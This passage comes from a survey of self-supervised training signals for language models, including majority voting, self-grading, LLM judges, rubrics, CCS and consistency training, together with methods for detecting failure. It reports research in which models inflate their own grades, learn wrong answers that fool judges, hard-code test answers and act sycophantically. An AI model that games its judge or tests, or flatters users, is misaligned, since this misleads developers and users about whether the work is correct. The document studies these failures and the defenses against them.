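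He and colleagues propose a quick test for choosing a model. They train each candidate on majority votes, with settings that speed up collapse, and record the update at which fewer than 1 percent of the rewards are accurate. Seven models lasted between 14 and 195 updates. Those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. The researchers say the test requires no correct answers, but they judge whether a reward is accurate by comparing it with the reward the true answer would give. A developer without an answer key would have to detect the collapse another way, for example by noticing that the model gives the same answer to every question.

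### Why wrong votes can give a useful update

The sharpening theory treats each question separately, so it can't explain why training on wrong majorities would improve answers to other questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, published in October, looked at whole batches instead. Each question contributes a gradient, which is the direction in which it pushes the weights. The update adds up these gradients and applies the sum to weights that all the questions share. The sum from majority votes can be written as

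G_vote = (1 − s)·G_true + E

where G_true is the sum that true answers would have given, s is the fraction of it that the votes fail to deliver, and E is the part that points elsewhere. A moderate s only shortens the step, while E turns it.

The size of E depends on how the errors combine. If 100 wrong votes each push the weights with a strength of 1, their sum has a length of about √100, or 10, when the directions are unrelated, and 100 when they are all the same. The useful parts of the gradients share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of questions. In a large enough batch, unrelated errors become small by comparison, however common they are.

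Wilson and colleagues measured the angle between the two sums in five Qwen and Llama models before training. They report its cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for every model.

They then deliberately flipped some of the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B. Flipping 20 percent at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by penalising the longest correct solutions and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones reduced it to 0.29. When this rule flipped 31 percent, the cosine fell to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly against the right direction.

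In the batches analysed, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the answer to that question. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the update from the votes still raised the expected true reward on 82 percent of them. Of 66 difficult test problems that started with a wrong majority, 13 had a correct one after 20 updates, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce.

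But similar updates did not produce equally good models. Over those 20 updates, the accuracy of the majority answer on 500 MATH problems rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with votes and to 84.5 percent with true answers. Doubling the batch did not close the gap in a shorter comparison. The researchers also caution that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so it is harder to attribute the gains here and in Shafayat's experiments to the votes. They expect voting to fail where one misconception causes errors on many questions, because those errors would push the updates in the same direction.

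### How one answer can take over

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, also from October, uses shared weights to explain the collapse. The theory starts from a simplified model with two possible answers, in which question i has the score

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

A positive score favours one answer and a negative score the other. Each question has its own number uᵢ, all questions share v, and λ sets how strongly v affects the scores. In a language model, v might be a general preference for a particular number, such as 0.

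1. At first, half the questions lean toward each answer. Voting strengthens each lean through uᵢ.
2. Random variation in the samples pushes v slightly toward one of the answers.
3. While the questions are still undecided, this push tilts their votes, and the tilted votes push v further in the same direction.
4. Once a question's leading answer has a probability above about 79 percent (with three samples per vote), the question starts to damp the common push instead of amplifying it.

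With N questions, each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the updates, so a larger set takes longer to reach the last step. Every update can affect v, so its growth does not slow down in the same way. Collapse becomes likely when the number of questions exceeds roughly

N_c = 2.6 / (λ² · ln(F*/F(p)))

Here p is the initial probability of each question's leading answer, F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) is the rate at which voting strengthens it, and F* is the highest value of F, about 0.096. The constant 2.6 comes from simulations. With λ = 0.1, the limit is about 370 questions at p = 0.6 and about 1,900 at p = 0.7. Above p = 0.79, the model predicts no collapse for any number of questions.

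In the simulations, 80 percent of the initial majorities were correct, but runs above the limit still fell to 50 percent accuracy as all the questions converged on one answer. Starting with mostly correct majorities is not enough, because training can change the majority answer, which sharpening theory assumes stays the same.

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compare the sums of two groups of three digits. With the shared direction removed, the network never collapsed, and restoring the direction made it collapse again. But the theory was poor at predicting which runs would collapse. Its best predictions from the initial network were right in 71 percent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been safe under the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

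Checking for a repeated answer can miss a failure in this kind of training. When the training also rewarded an even balance between the two answers, the Transformer stopped giving the same one every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance. It had settled on an arbitrary rule that produced both answers.

### How far the two accounts agree

According to both October papers, the outcome depends on whether errors share a direction, but the papers cover different lengths of training. Wilson's team measured individual updates and runs of 20, whereas the collapse on DAPO began after hundreds. Errors can mostly cancel within each update and still leave a small push in a common direction, which adds up over many updates.

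Wilson's own data show some sign of such a push. Across nine successive updates, the errors had an average cosine of 0.030 with one another, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, and they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. This could be the start of the process that Ding describes. Confirming it would require tracking the errors in a pretrained language model until the model collapses, which neither study did.

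Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions so that errors cancel, while the other results show that training collapses on large question sets rather than small ones. These findings can both be right, because variety improves each update but a larger set leaves more questions undecided for longer. The evidence supports a short run on many questions or a longer one on few, but not leaving training to run on a large set without checks.

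Fixed votes involve a similar compromise. They prevented collapse in Shafayat's experiments. But in Wilson's measurements, votes from the original model produced much less of the useful update than votes from the current model, even though the original model's votes were nearly as accurate.

### Agreement about what someone wants

The language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers could see the collapse because they had the true answers. Nearly all the questions had one short answer. Voting on the bill-splitting function would be harder, because 32 correct programs could all be written differently. Someone would have to decide which differences matter, and grouping the programs by their output on two round sums would again hide the lost cent.

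He and colleagues see more promise in tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, such as 24, Qwen3 models that checked their own solutions kept improving, although their rewards became less accurate for a time. These solutions can be checked with simple arithmetic, but no similar calculation can show whether a program does what its user intended.

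Open-ended tasks can also have several good outcomes, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that their quality may depend on context, preferences or long-term consequences. The survey also warns that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they rely less on independent evidence. Samples from one model are not independent evidence about a user, because they tend to make the same assumptions. If the model assumes that any bill a user mentions should be split equally, the error recurs across many requests, so a larger batch will not cancel it.

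Suppose a user asks a model to split a bill and wants each person to pay for what they ordered. If 30 of 32 samples divide the bill equally and the other two ask which method the user prefers, the two that ask get no reward under a majority vote. Over many such requests, the vote would train the model to stop asking. Confidence rewards would also favour equal division, since the usual reading of a request is generally the easiest to predict.

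## Detecting and preventing a policy that fools its own judge

A majority vote can reward a model for repeating the same wrong answer, and a judge can reward it for wrong answers that look right. The problem is easiest to see when a model grades its own answer and receives the grade as its reward.

### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on film reviews (positive or negative), single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. An external score measured performance on each task. For summaries it was ROUGE, which counts the overlap with a reference summary. They compared three conditions:

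- Control: the model only answers, and the external score is its reward.
- Honest: the model also grades its answer from 0 to 1, but the external score is still its reward.
- Selfgrade: the model's grade is its reward.

Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 in the Selfgrade condition, while its external score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in Control. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average external score, reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews.

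When the grades no longer set the reward, inflation fell to about 0.55 on summaries and was near zero or negative on the other two tasks. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so the difference comes from whether the grade sets the reward. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from a difference in scale, since a good summary can share few words with the reference.

A short argument shows why inflated grades win. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model can always give itself a 1. Let r, which is below 1, be the most that honest grading can earn on average, and let γ be the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. A model that always awards itself 1 collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), and no strategy can collect more. If it grades honestly once and then follows the best strategy, it collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at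 least

1/(1 − γ) − (r + γ/(1 − γ)) = 1 − r

which is always positive. If honest grading earns 0.2 on average, an inflated grade gains 0.8.

The argument applies only to the grade. Once every answer gets a 1, good and bad answers earn the same reward, so training no longer pushes their quality up or down. This may explain why Llama mostly abandoned the task, while Mistral still got 75 percent of the arithmetic right as it inflated its grades.

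Self-rewarding loops that use direct preference optimisation (DPO) largely avoid this shortcut, because they discard pairs of answers with equal scores. But the policy can still learn to write wrong answers that its judge accepts.

### Wrong answers that pass more often

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this with Qwen3 models on GSM8K. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, judged them, and trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning by switching off its thinking mode and asking only for a final answer and a short explanation. This kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to catch. Zhou checked the answers against a key that neither the policy nor the judge saw.

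During training, the share of its own answers that Qwen3-4B judged correct on 1,319 test problems rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed near 20 percent. The model was already a poor judge before training, when it accepted 65 percent of wrong answers.

A rising pass rate could mean that the judge had become more lenient or that the answers had become more convincing. To find out which, Zhou had the original judge score wrong answers to 128 of the problems, from before and after training. It accepted 65 percent of the earlier answers and 89 percent of the later ones, so the answers themselves had changed. The wrong answers that passed were shorter than before and cleanly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors.

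An oracle control used the same data and training method but rewarded agreement with the answer key instead of the judge's verdict. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy barely changed. With the judge's verdict as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points in this comparison while accuracy stayed flat. The inflated pass rate therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdict, not from DPO itself.

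Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, although the policy had never trained against them. These figures come from one of three runs:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

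Requiring judges from all three families to agree was of limited help because they tended to accept the same wrong answers. When Zhou used their unanimous verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge not used in training rose from 56 to 85 percent.

The effect does not appear in every run. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

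Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern with separate judges that did not change during training. Across 12 combinations of small policies and judges, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, while acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. One accepted solution correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

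Better judges limited the damage. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 33 to 9 percent when it trained against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but stayed at 33 percent with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. But size alone was a poor guide to a judge's reliability. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Qwen accepted 47 percent of this policy's wrong answers late in training, Llama 76 percent and OLMo 89 percent.

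Wang also trained both policies on true answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved by 5.4 points, so the judge was the reason it had failed to improve before. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even with true answers, so the judge was not the only reason it had failed to improve.

### Calculating the judge–truth gap

The judge–truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let A be the policy's accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate p has one part from correct answers and one from wrong ones:

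p = A·(1 − FNR) + (1 − A)·FPR

Subtracting A gives

gap = (1 − A)·FPR − A·FNR

Before training, Zhou's figures for Qwen3-4B were A = 0.209, FPR = 0.651 and FNR = 0.036:

gap = 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.51

Afterwards, with A = 0.202, FPR = 0.906 and FNR = 0.035:

gap = 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 = 0.72

The error rates are from a single run. The average gap over three runs was 0.735.

Since FPR cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − A. The gap can reach 0.8 if a policy is right 20 percent of the time, but only 0.1 if it is right 90 percent of the time. When Zhou let the model reason before answering and tested it on another set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 84 percent and the gap was 0.086.

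But the judge in that test still accepted 54 percent of wrong answers. The gap was small because the model gave few wrong answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes more generally that a judge that accepts almost everything looks accurate when the model is usually right. The gap is negative when the judge rejects more correct answers than it accepts wrong ones, as on TruthfulQA (−0.041).

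Accuracy can also be low without artificial limits on reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B solved 30 percent of a set of recent programming problems while reasoning normally, and the gap was 0.275 before any training. Developers are most likely to need a model's own judgment on tasks like these, where the model often fails and nobody has an answer key.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject an answer when unsure, but it still accepted 71.9 percent of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before it could use the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched. On the same 128-problem subset, false acceptances fell to 1.2 percent, even though the policy's answer stayed in the prompt throughout.

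If a solution adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31, an ordinary judge may miss the error in the last step because the calculation looks neat. A judge that has already written its own answer, 41, has to reject the solution because the two answers differ.

A judge that solves a problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-acceptance rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which here was about 7 percent. The actual rate under the first instruction was 71.9 percent, so the policy's answers must have influenced the judge's solutions.

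The repair also worked as a training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched its own. Over two rounds and three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

This test was favourable because the judge solved about 93 percent of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20 percent. If both reasoned equally well, the judge's answer would be much like another sample from the policy, and accepting a match would reward agreement among samples. Like majority voting, this would be unreliable when the samples share errors. Zhou notes that the result depends on the judge and policy making largely independent errors.

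The repair was only partial on programming problems. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and let judges choose among them. When an 8-billion-parameter judge first worked out its own solution, the gap for the programs it chose fell from 0.378 to 0.227. When Qwen3-1.7B itself was the judge, the same step raised the gap from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of the solutions it committed to were wrong.

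Exact matching is also impossible for most open-ended requests, since two good essays rarely match word for word. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this for future work. For the bill-splitting function, a judge could write a test before reading the program, such as dividing 10 dollars among three people and checking that the shares add up to 10 dollars, which would catch the missing cent. But if the user wanted each person to pay for what they ordered, a judge that had committed to equal shares would reject the correct program and accept one that split the bill equally.

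### Judges that prefer their own answers

A judge may also favour answers because it wrote them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), an early study of this bias, linked models' preference for their own news summaries to their ability to recognise them. This preference is hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes, because a model that got a question wrong is also likely to misjudge other answers to it.

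*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) compared how often a judge preferred its own inferior answer with how often it preferred another model's similarly inferior answer to the same question. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own inferior answers with an average probability of 39 percent, but only 7 percentage points remained after correcting for its preference for the other model's inferior answers. About half of the earlier findings re-examined in the paper were no longer statistically significant after this correction.

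Newer models still show the bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could check, so the correct verdicts were known. GPT-5 judged about 97 percent of software tests correctly, but when code had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own code as an unrelated model's. On an instruction-following benchmark, the bias was statistically significant for only two of 12 judges. On a medical benchmark with subjective criteria, it shifted scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

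A judge's preference for its own outputs may depend partly on what it is told about authorship. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge selections of story constraints, which carry no trace of a model's writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the author was hidden. Judges scored a selection higher when a label attributed it to them and lower when the label named another model, whether or not the label was true.

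Hiding the author's name is therefore sensible, but it can't hide a familiar style. Replacing the judge with a reward model may not help either. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that reward models also favour or penalise the styles of particular models, and that a simple correction to their activations did not fix this.

If every candidate comes from the policy, a judge's general preference for its own writing raises all the scores and doesn't necessarily change their order. This preference matters more when the training loop compares the policy's answers with another model's, or when the developer uses the same model to decide whether training worked. A judge that overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself is a problem whether or not all the candidates come from the policy.

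### Hacking a rubric

Developers often divide a judgment into a rubric of separate criteria because it seems easier to check whether an answer mentions a side effect than whether it is good. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this fails. The judge can apply the rubric wrongly, or the rubric can leave out something important.

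To measure the judge's errors, they had three stronger judges check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied since the previous check. With a weak training judge and medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a strong training judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both training judges made similar kinds of errors, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion.

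Training with a stronger judge did not make up for the rubric's flaws. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of medical questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The rubrics covered little of what a person would object to, because about 90 percent of their weight rewarded answers for including certain content and less than 9 percent went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent.

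*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked this kind of divergence by having the training judge and a stronger judge score the same answers every 20 updates. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at about 31 percent near update 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent.

As a remedy, they dropped a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each update, so the policy could not rely on satisfying the same ones every time. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points when none were dropped.

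A stronger judge can still be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained against judges that reason before scoring could also get higher scores from other judges without doing the task better.

### Checking a training run

Checking whether a policy is fooling its own judge requires a small trusted sample, as checking coherent labels does. For mathematics, a hidden answer key can supply the sample. For open-ended work, experts have to examine a random selection of the policy's outputs and, where possible, ask the users what they wanted.

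The developer should keep this sample out of both training and any work on the judge's prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

The most useful number to track is the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both describe how to estimate a judge's error rates from a small set with trusted labels. The precision of the estimated false-acceptance rate depends on how many wrong answers the set contains. With 100 wrong answers, a measured rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If the policy is right 90 percent of the time, finding 100 wrong answers takes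 about 1,000 labels.

These rates have to come from the current policy's answers. Rearranging the formula for the pass rate gives an estimate of accuracy:

A = (p − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

If a developer had measured the error rates of Zhou's judge before training and used them to correct the pass rate afterwards, the estimated accuracy would have been (0.938 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.036 − 0.651), or about 92 percent. The true accuracy was about 20 percent. The correction would have misled the developer because training had changed the kind of wrong answers the judge saw.

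If a separate judge with fixed weights provides the reward, the policy's updates at least cannot change the judge. Another judge, preferably from a different developer, can score the same answers without contributing to the reward. If its scores fall while the training judge's rise, something has probably gone wrong, since a constant bias in either judge would not cause this. But if both judges' scores rise, the policy may have fooled both. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Reviewers should therefore examine a random sample of answers as well as those on which the judges disagree.

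The developer should choose a stopping rule before training begins, so that a rising reward can't influence the choice. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping after the score on a separate evaluation falls several times in a row, and keeping the best saved version of the policy. Its evidence comes only from simulated training curves. Still, the idea suits runs like one in *What Broke & Why* (2026), where the training score rose while accuracy on separate questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

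Zhou's policy might never have triggered that rule, because its accuracy stayed flat. A rule that covers both cases could work like this:

1. Before training, measure accuracy and the false-acceptance rate on the trusted sample, which should include at least 100 wrong answers.
2. Repeat both measurements every 20 updates, using new answers from the current policy.
3. Stop if accuracy falls at three checks in a row, or if the false-acceptance rate rises by more than 15 points without a clear gain in accuracy.
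4. Go back to the saved version with the highest accuracy and test it once on fresh trusted examples, because the best of many noisy results is usually partly luck.

In Zhou's experiment, the false-acceptance rate rose by about 25 points, so step 3 would have stopped the run. The thresholds here are only illustrative, and a smaller sample would need wider ones to avoid false alarms.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This difference should shrink as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score. The measure could save some labelling, but it can't detect an incomplete rubric.

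The checks should continue until training ends. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge and saw reward hacking in six of eight settings. It began as early as update 68 and as late as update 478, so a developer who stopped checking after 400 clean updates could have missed it.

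## Judging whether the signal carries the model's understanding of intent

A hidden answer key shows when a judge has started to accept wrong sums, but nobody has such a key to what users want. The hope that a model's own judgment can fill the gap rests on three separate claims:

1. The model represents what the person giving the task wants, including what they would object to if they knew of it.
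2. The training signal depends on that representation, and not on something that usually accompanies it.
3. The trained policy acts on it, including when no one is scoring.

Evidence that a model has a concept doesn't show that the training signal carries it or that the trained model acts on it. Zhou's judge could solve most of its test problems but still accepted most of the policy's wrong answers, so the signal left out information the model had. The model that learned to answer "0" to science questions still worked out the right number on the way, so training had damaged its behaviour but not its knowledge. Both examples come from tasks with known answers. There is much less evidence about intent, and most of it concerns only whether the model has the concept.

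### One coding request under five signals

Suppose a user asks for the bill-splitting function and attaches two tests: 100 dollars among four people and 90 dollars among three. One program divides the bill and hands out any leftover cents. Another returns stored answers of 25 and 30 for the two tested cases and zero for anything else. Both programs pass. The user never forbade stored answers but would certainly object to them. Based on how each method works, the five signals would probably treat the two programs as follows.

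A CCS probe would compare "This program does what the user asked. Yes" with the same text ending in "No". Changing the answer changes whether the text is right about what the user asked, but it also changes whether the text matches the test results. If passing the tests is the more prominent feature, the probe equally favours a program that does what the user asked and one that only passes the tests.

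When labels are chosen for coherence, the result depends heavily on the other examples in the set. If nearly every program that passes its tests is also honest, "passes" and "does what the user wanted" give almost the same labels, and both are easy to predict, so coherence barely favors either. If many of the programs are lookup tables that hard-code the answers, the result depends on the base model's associations. These would probably favor "does what the user wanted", since programmers often write about hard-coded answers and rarely approve of them.

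A judge that applies a principle about the user's intention should reject the lookup table, because anyone who reads the code can see the trick. It would be less reliable on a subtler fault such as the missing cent.

Self-scoring has the same strength but a weaker safeguard. Yuan's judging prompt doesn't tell the judge to consider whether a program works on inputs outside the tests. If the policy learns to present its lookup table with a confident explanation, the judge may give that answer the top score, and the next round's judge will have trained on it.

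Under a majority vote, the result depends on what counts as the same answer. If the vote compares outputs on the two tests, every passing program is in the majority and the lookup-table shortcut earns full reward. If it compares outputs on 50 fresh sums, the lookup table loses unless most samples took the shortcut. But on fresh sums, programs without the shortcut also disagree with one another if they give the spare cent to different people. A confidence reward would favour whichever program has the more predictable text.

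### What people still supply

In nearly all of these cases, the outcome depends on a person's choice of the question, the mix of examples, the principle or the inputs to compare, so the published methods need more human input than the word "unsupervised" suggests.

| Method | Wording, principles and rules | Labels and seed data | Evaluation | Where approval can re-enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Question templates; a rule that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts | None for fitting; labels to decide which direction means "true" | Benchmark labels | The probe may find what people would call true |
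| ICM | A task description; rules about which labels contradict each other | None in the basic method | Benchmark labels, human preferences, a production reward model | The base model's idea of "helpful"; the evaluation |
| Constitutional AI | Principles and instructions for critique | Human comparisons on helpfulness; human-written requests | Crowdworkers' comparisons | The starting model and the helpfulness labels |
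| Self-rewarding | A judging prompt, chosen by its agreement with human rankings | Human answers; judging examples filtered by human rankings | GPT-4's comparisons and blind human ones | The rankings behind the seed data |
| Majority vote | Problems with one short answer; a way to extract it | None for the vote; sometimes earlier training on worked solutions | Answer keys, sometimes also used to decide when to stop | Little in mathematics; on open-ended tasks, the choice of what counts as the same answer |

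ICM uses the least human input. For the assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, Wen and colleagues described the task in one sentence, which said that one output was more helpful, harmless and honest than the other. But the final evaluation still relied on predicted human approval, because a production reward model scored the assistant. Suppose one of two otherwise identical assistants loses a cent in a tenth of its programs, and the reviewers whose judgments trained the reward model never noticed such faults. The reward model will then give both assistants the same average score, even though there may be a large difference in how often users got what they wanted.

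Even a benchmark's golden labels can contain a model's judgment. For GSM8K, Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the intermediate steps of each solution against the reference.

If the judge has already been through RLHF, it learned what counts as "better" partly from what reviewers liked, so when asked about the user's intent, it may predict approval instead. This is a reason to prefer base models as judges, but not a conclusive one, because a base model was also trained on a lot of text about what people approve of.

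### Few candidates and few bits

Collin Burns, the lead author of the CCS paper, has made perhaps the best argument that an unsupervised method could get past human opinion. It concerns truth, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Truth helps a model predict text, much as sentiment does, so a capable model will probably represent it, perhaps in a simple form.
2. Few other features obey the rules of logic as truth does. On an ordinary question, a model has reason to represent what is true and what people would think, but hardly what Bill Gates in particular would think, unless the prompt mentions him.
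3. A method like CCS can list the candidates by finding one, then searching for another that is uncorrelated with it.
4. Choosing among n candidates takes log₂ n bits of information. Burns expects to need one to three bits, which means two to eight candidates, and even 1,024 candidates would need only ten.

The last few bits might not require labels either. On questions that no person can answer, a feature for "what people would say" should stay near 50 percent, while a feature for what a superhuman model has worked out itself should give a confident answer. Burns estimated a chance of about 75 to 80 percent that future models will represent truth in a usable way or that developers can easily make them do so.

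The list of candidates is probably longer than this suggests. Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS rule. Their experiments with Alice are weaker evidence against Burns, because the prompt itself introduced Alice. Their PolitiFact result is harder to explain this way, because the methods labelled claims by party instead of accuracy even though the prompt had asked only about accuracy. The search therefore has to rule out any prominent feature of the data, as well as different people's points of view.

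Even if only a few bits are needed, someone must be able to supply them. A label eliminates a candidate only if the candidate gets that case wrong and a person knows it. Labeling the lookup table as "not what the user wanted" eliminates "passes the tests" but not "what a careful reviewer would approve", because a careful reviewer would reject the table too. Separating careful approval from intent requires a case that fools careful reviewers, and nobody can label such a case at the time.

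Unanswerable questions avoid this problem for beliefs about the world, since people know that they don't know whether some obscure conjecture is true. They are less useful for approval because reviewers often confidently approve work they cannot check, as they did with wrong answers after RLHF. A feature that tracked their approval would therefore also indicate confidence. The faked footage of the diamond has the same effect, since the person watching it feels sure of what they see.

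Burns never presented the CCS results as a solution to this problem, and guessed that current models may represent only something like "what a human would say is true". If CCS had found only that feature, it would probably still score well on questions that people can answer.

### Consistency across related requests

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models to be self-consistent, which does not require finding a truth feature. They object that training normally scores each answer alone, while some faults appear only when answers are compared. Their main example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. A reply that confirms a user's guess may look reasonable until one sees that the model's reply changes with the guess.

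They describe the remedy with two relations. R says how two inputs are related, and S says how the outputs should then be related. The score is

φ = −1 if R holds and S does not, and 0 otherwise

and training maximises

(ordinary training objective) + λ · (average φ)

where λ sets the importance of consistency.

In the bill-splitting example, let R hold when two requests are identical except for the sums in their tests, and let S require the two programs to return the same shares on fresh sums. Lookup tables violate the rule because each stores different answers. Programs that calculate the shares satisfy it as long as they assign spare cents in the same way. The rule detects the lookup tables without anyone labelling a program, and it would work even if every reviewer had approved them.

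But a person still had to decide that the test sums should make no difference. A policy that always divides the bill equally obeys the rule perfectly, even if the user wants each person to pay for what they ordered. Consistency can remove an irrelevant influence, but it can't correct a model that has missed something the user wants.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model can avoid contradicting itself by committing to very little, so they want consistency training either to run alongside an objective that rewards helpfulness or to keep the model close to the original. They also warn that if human feedback defines what counts as consistent, the method will have the same failures as human feedback.

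Training a model on its own judgments can reduce some faults and worsen others. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to misbehave in controlled ways, then applied seven consistency methods to them, including a form of self-rewarding with a rubric. Some models had learned reward hacking, such as hard-coding the answers to tests, while others had learned sycophancy, confirming users' answers to problems about greatest common divisors. With the five methods that generate training labels, reward hacking decreased in 63 percent of runs, but sycophancy decreased in only 25 percent and usually got worse.

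Their explanation is that agreeing with the user is one habit that stays the same across changes in wording and sampling, while reward hacking takes many different forms. When a model is consistently wrong about what someone wants, consistency training strengthens the error.

As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on one of the models' own answers per prompt, without any scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70 percent of these runs, and sycophancy barely changed. The consistency criterion may therefore have done little to reduce reward hacking and may be partly responsible for the sycophancy. In one larger exploratory test, with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking increased.

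Their results also weaken the case for avoiding models that have been through RLHF. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in base versions of Llama 3.1, while the average change in the instruction-tuned versions was close to zero. Earlier training on approval seems to have protected them from this fault. But all the faults were artificial, and one that arises in ordinary training might respond differently.

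### When the learned concept is the way people judge

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, has objected that a model may learn the wrong version of a human concept even when it learns from people extremely well. In Gao's example, a person decides which objects are trees using a mental procedure that a good enough fake can fool. A network that has to predict the person's answers benefits from representing the output of that procedure, including its mistakes. The conclusion the person would reach after studying all the relevant biology is much less useful for predicting what they will say today, and they might never settle on one answer.

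The same would apply to values. A model trained on human text learns how people judge, and a system that optimises hard for that judgment will find outputs that people would wrongly approve. In the coding example, the model would learn to write programs that pass review, whether or not they work.

Gao accepts that a direct translator of the model's knowledge might in principle have a short description, but a short description can still require an enormous amount of computation. By analogy, someone with a computer that simulates the world molecule by molecule may understand perfectly that you are asking about the real tree and still have no idea how to find it among the molecules.

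For everyday requests, the objection seems too strong. Human text includes people's second thoughts, as when programmers approve a change and later file a bug report, or customers praise a product and then ask for a refund. To predict those later texts, a model needs some grasp of what people object to once they find out about it, which is close to the definition of intent. The lookup table is one such case, because developers have discovered many like it.

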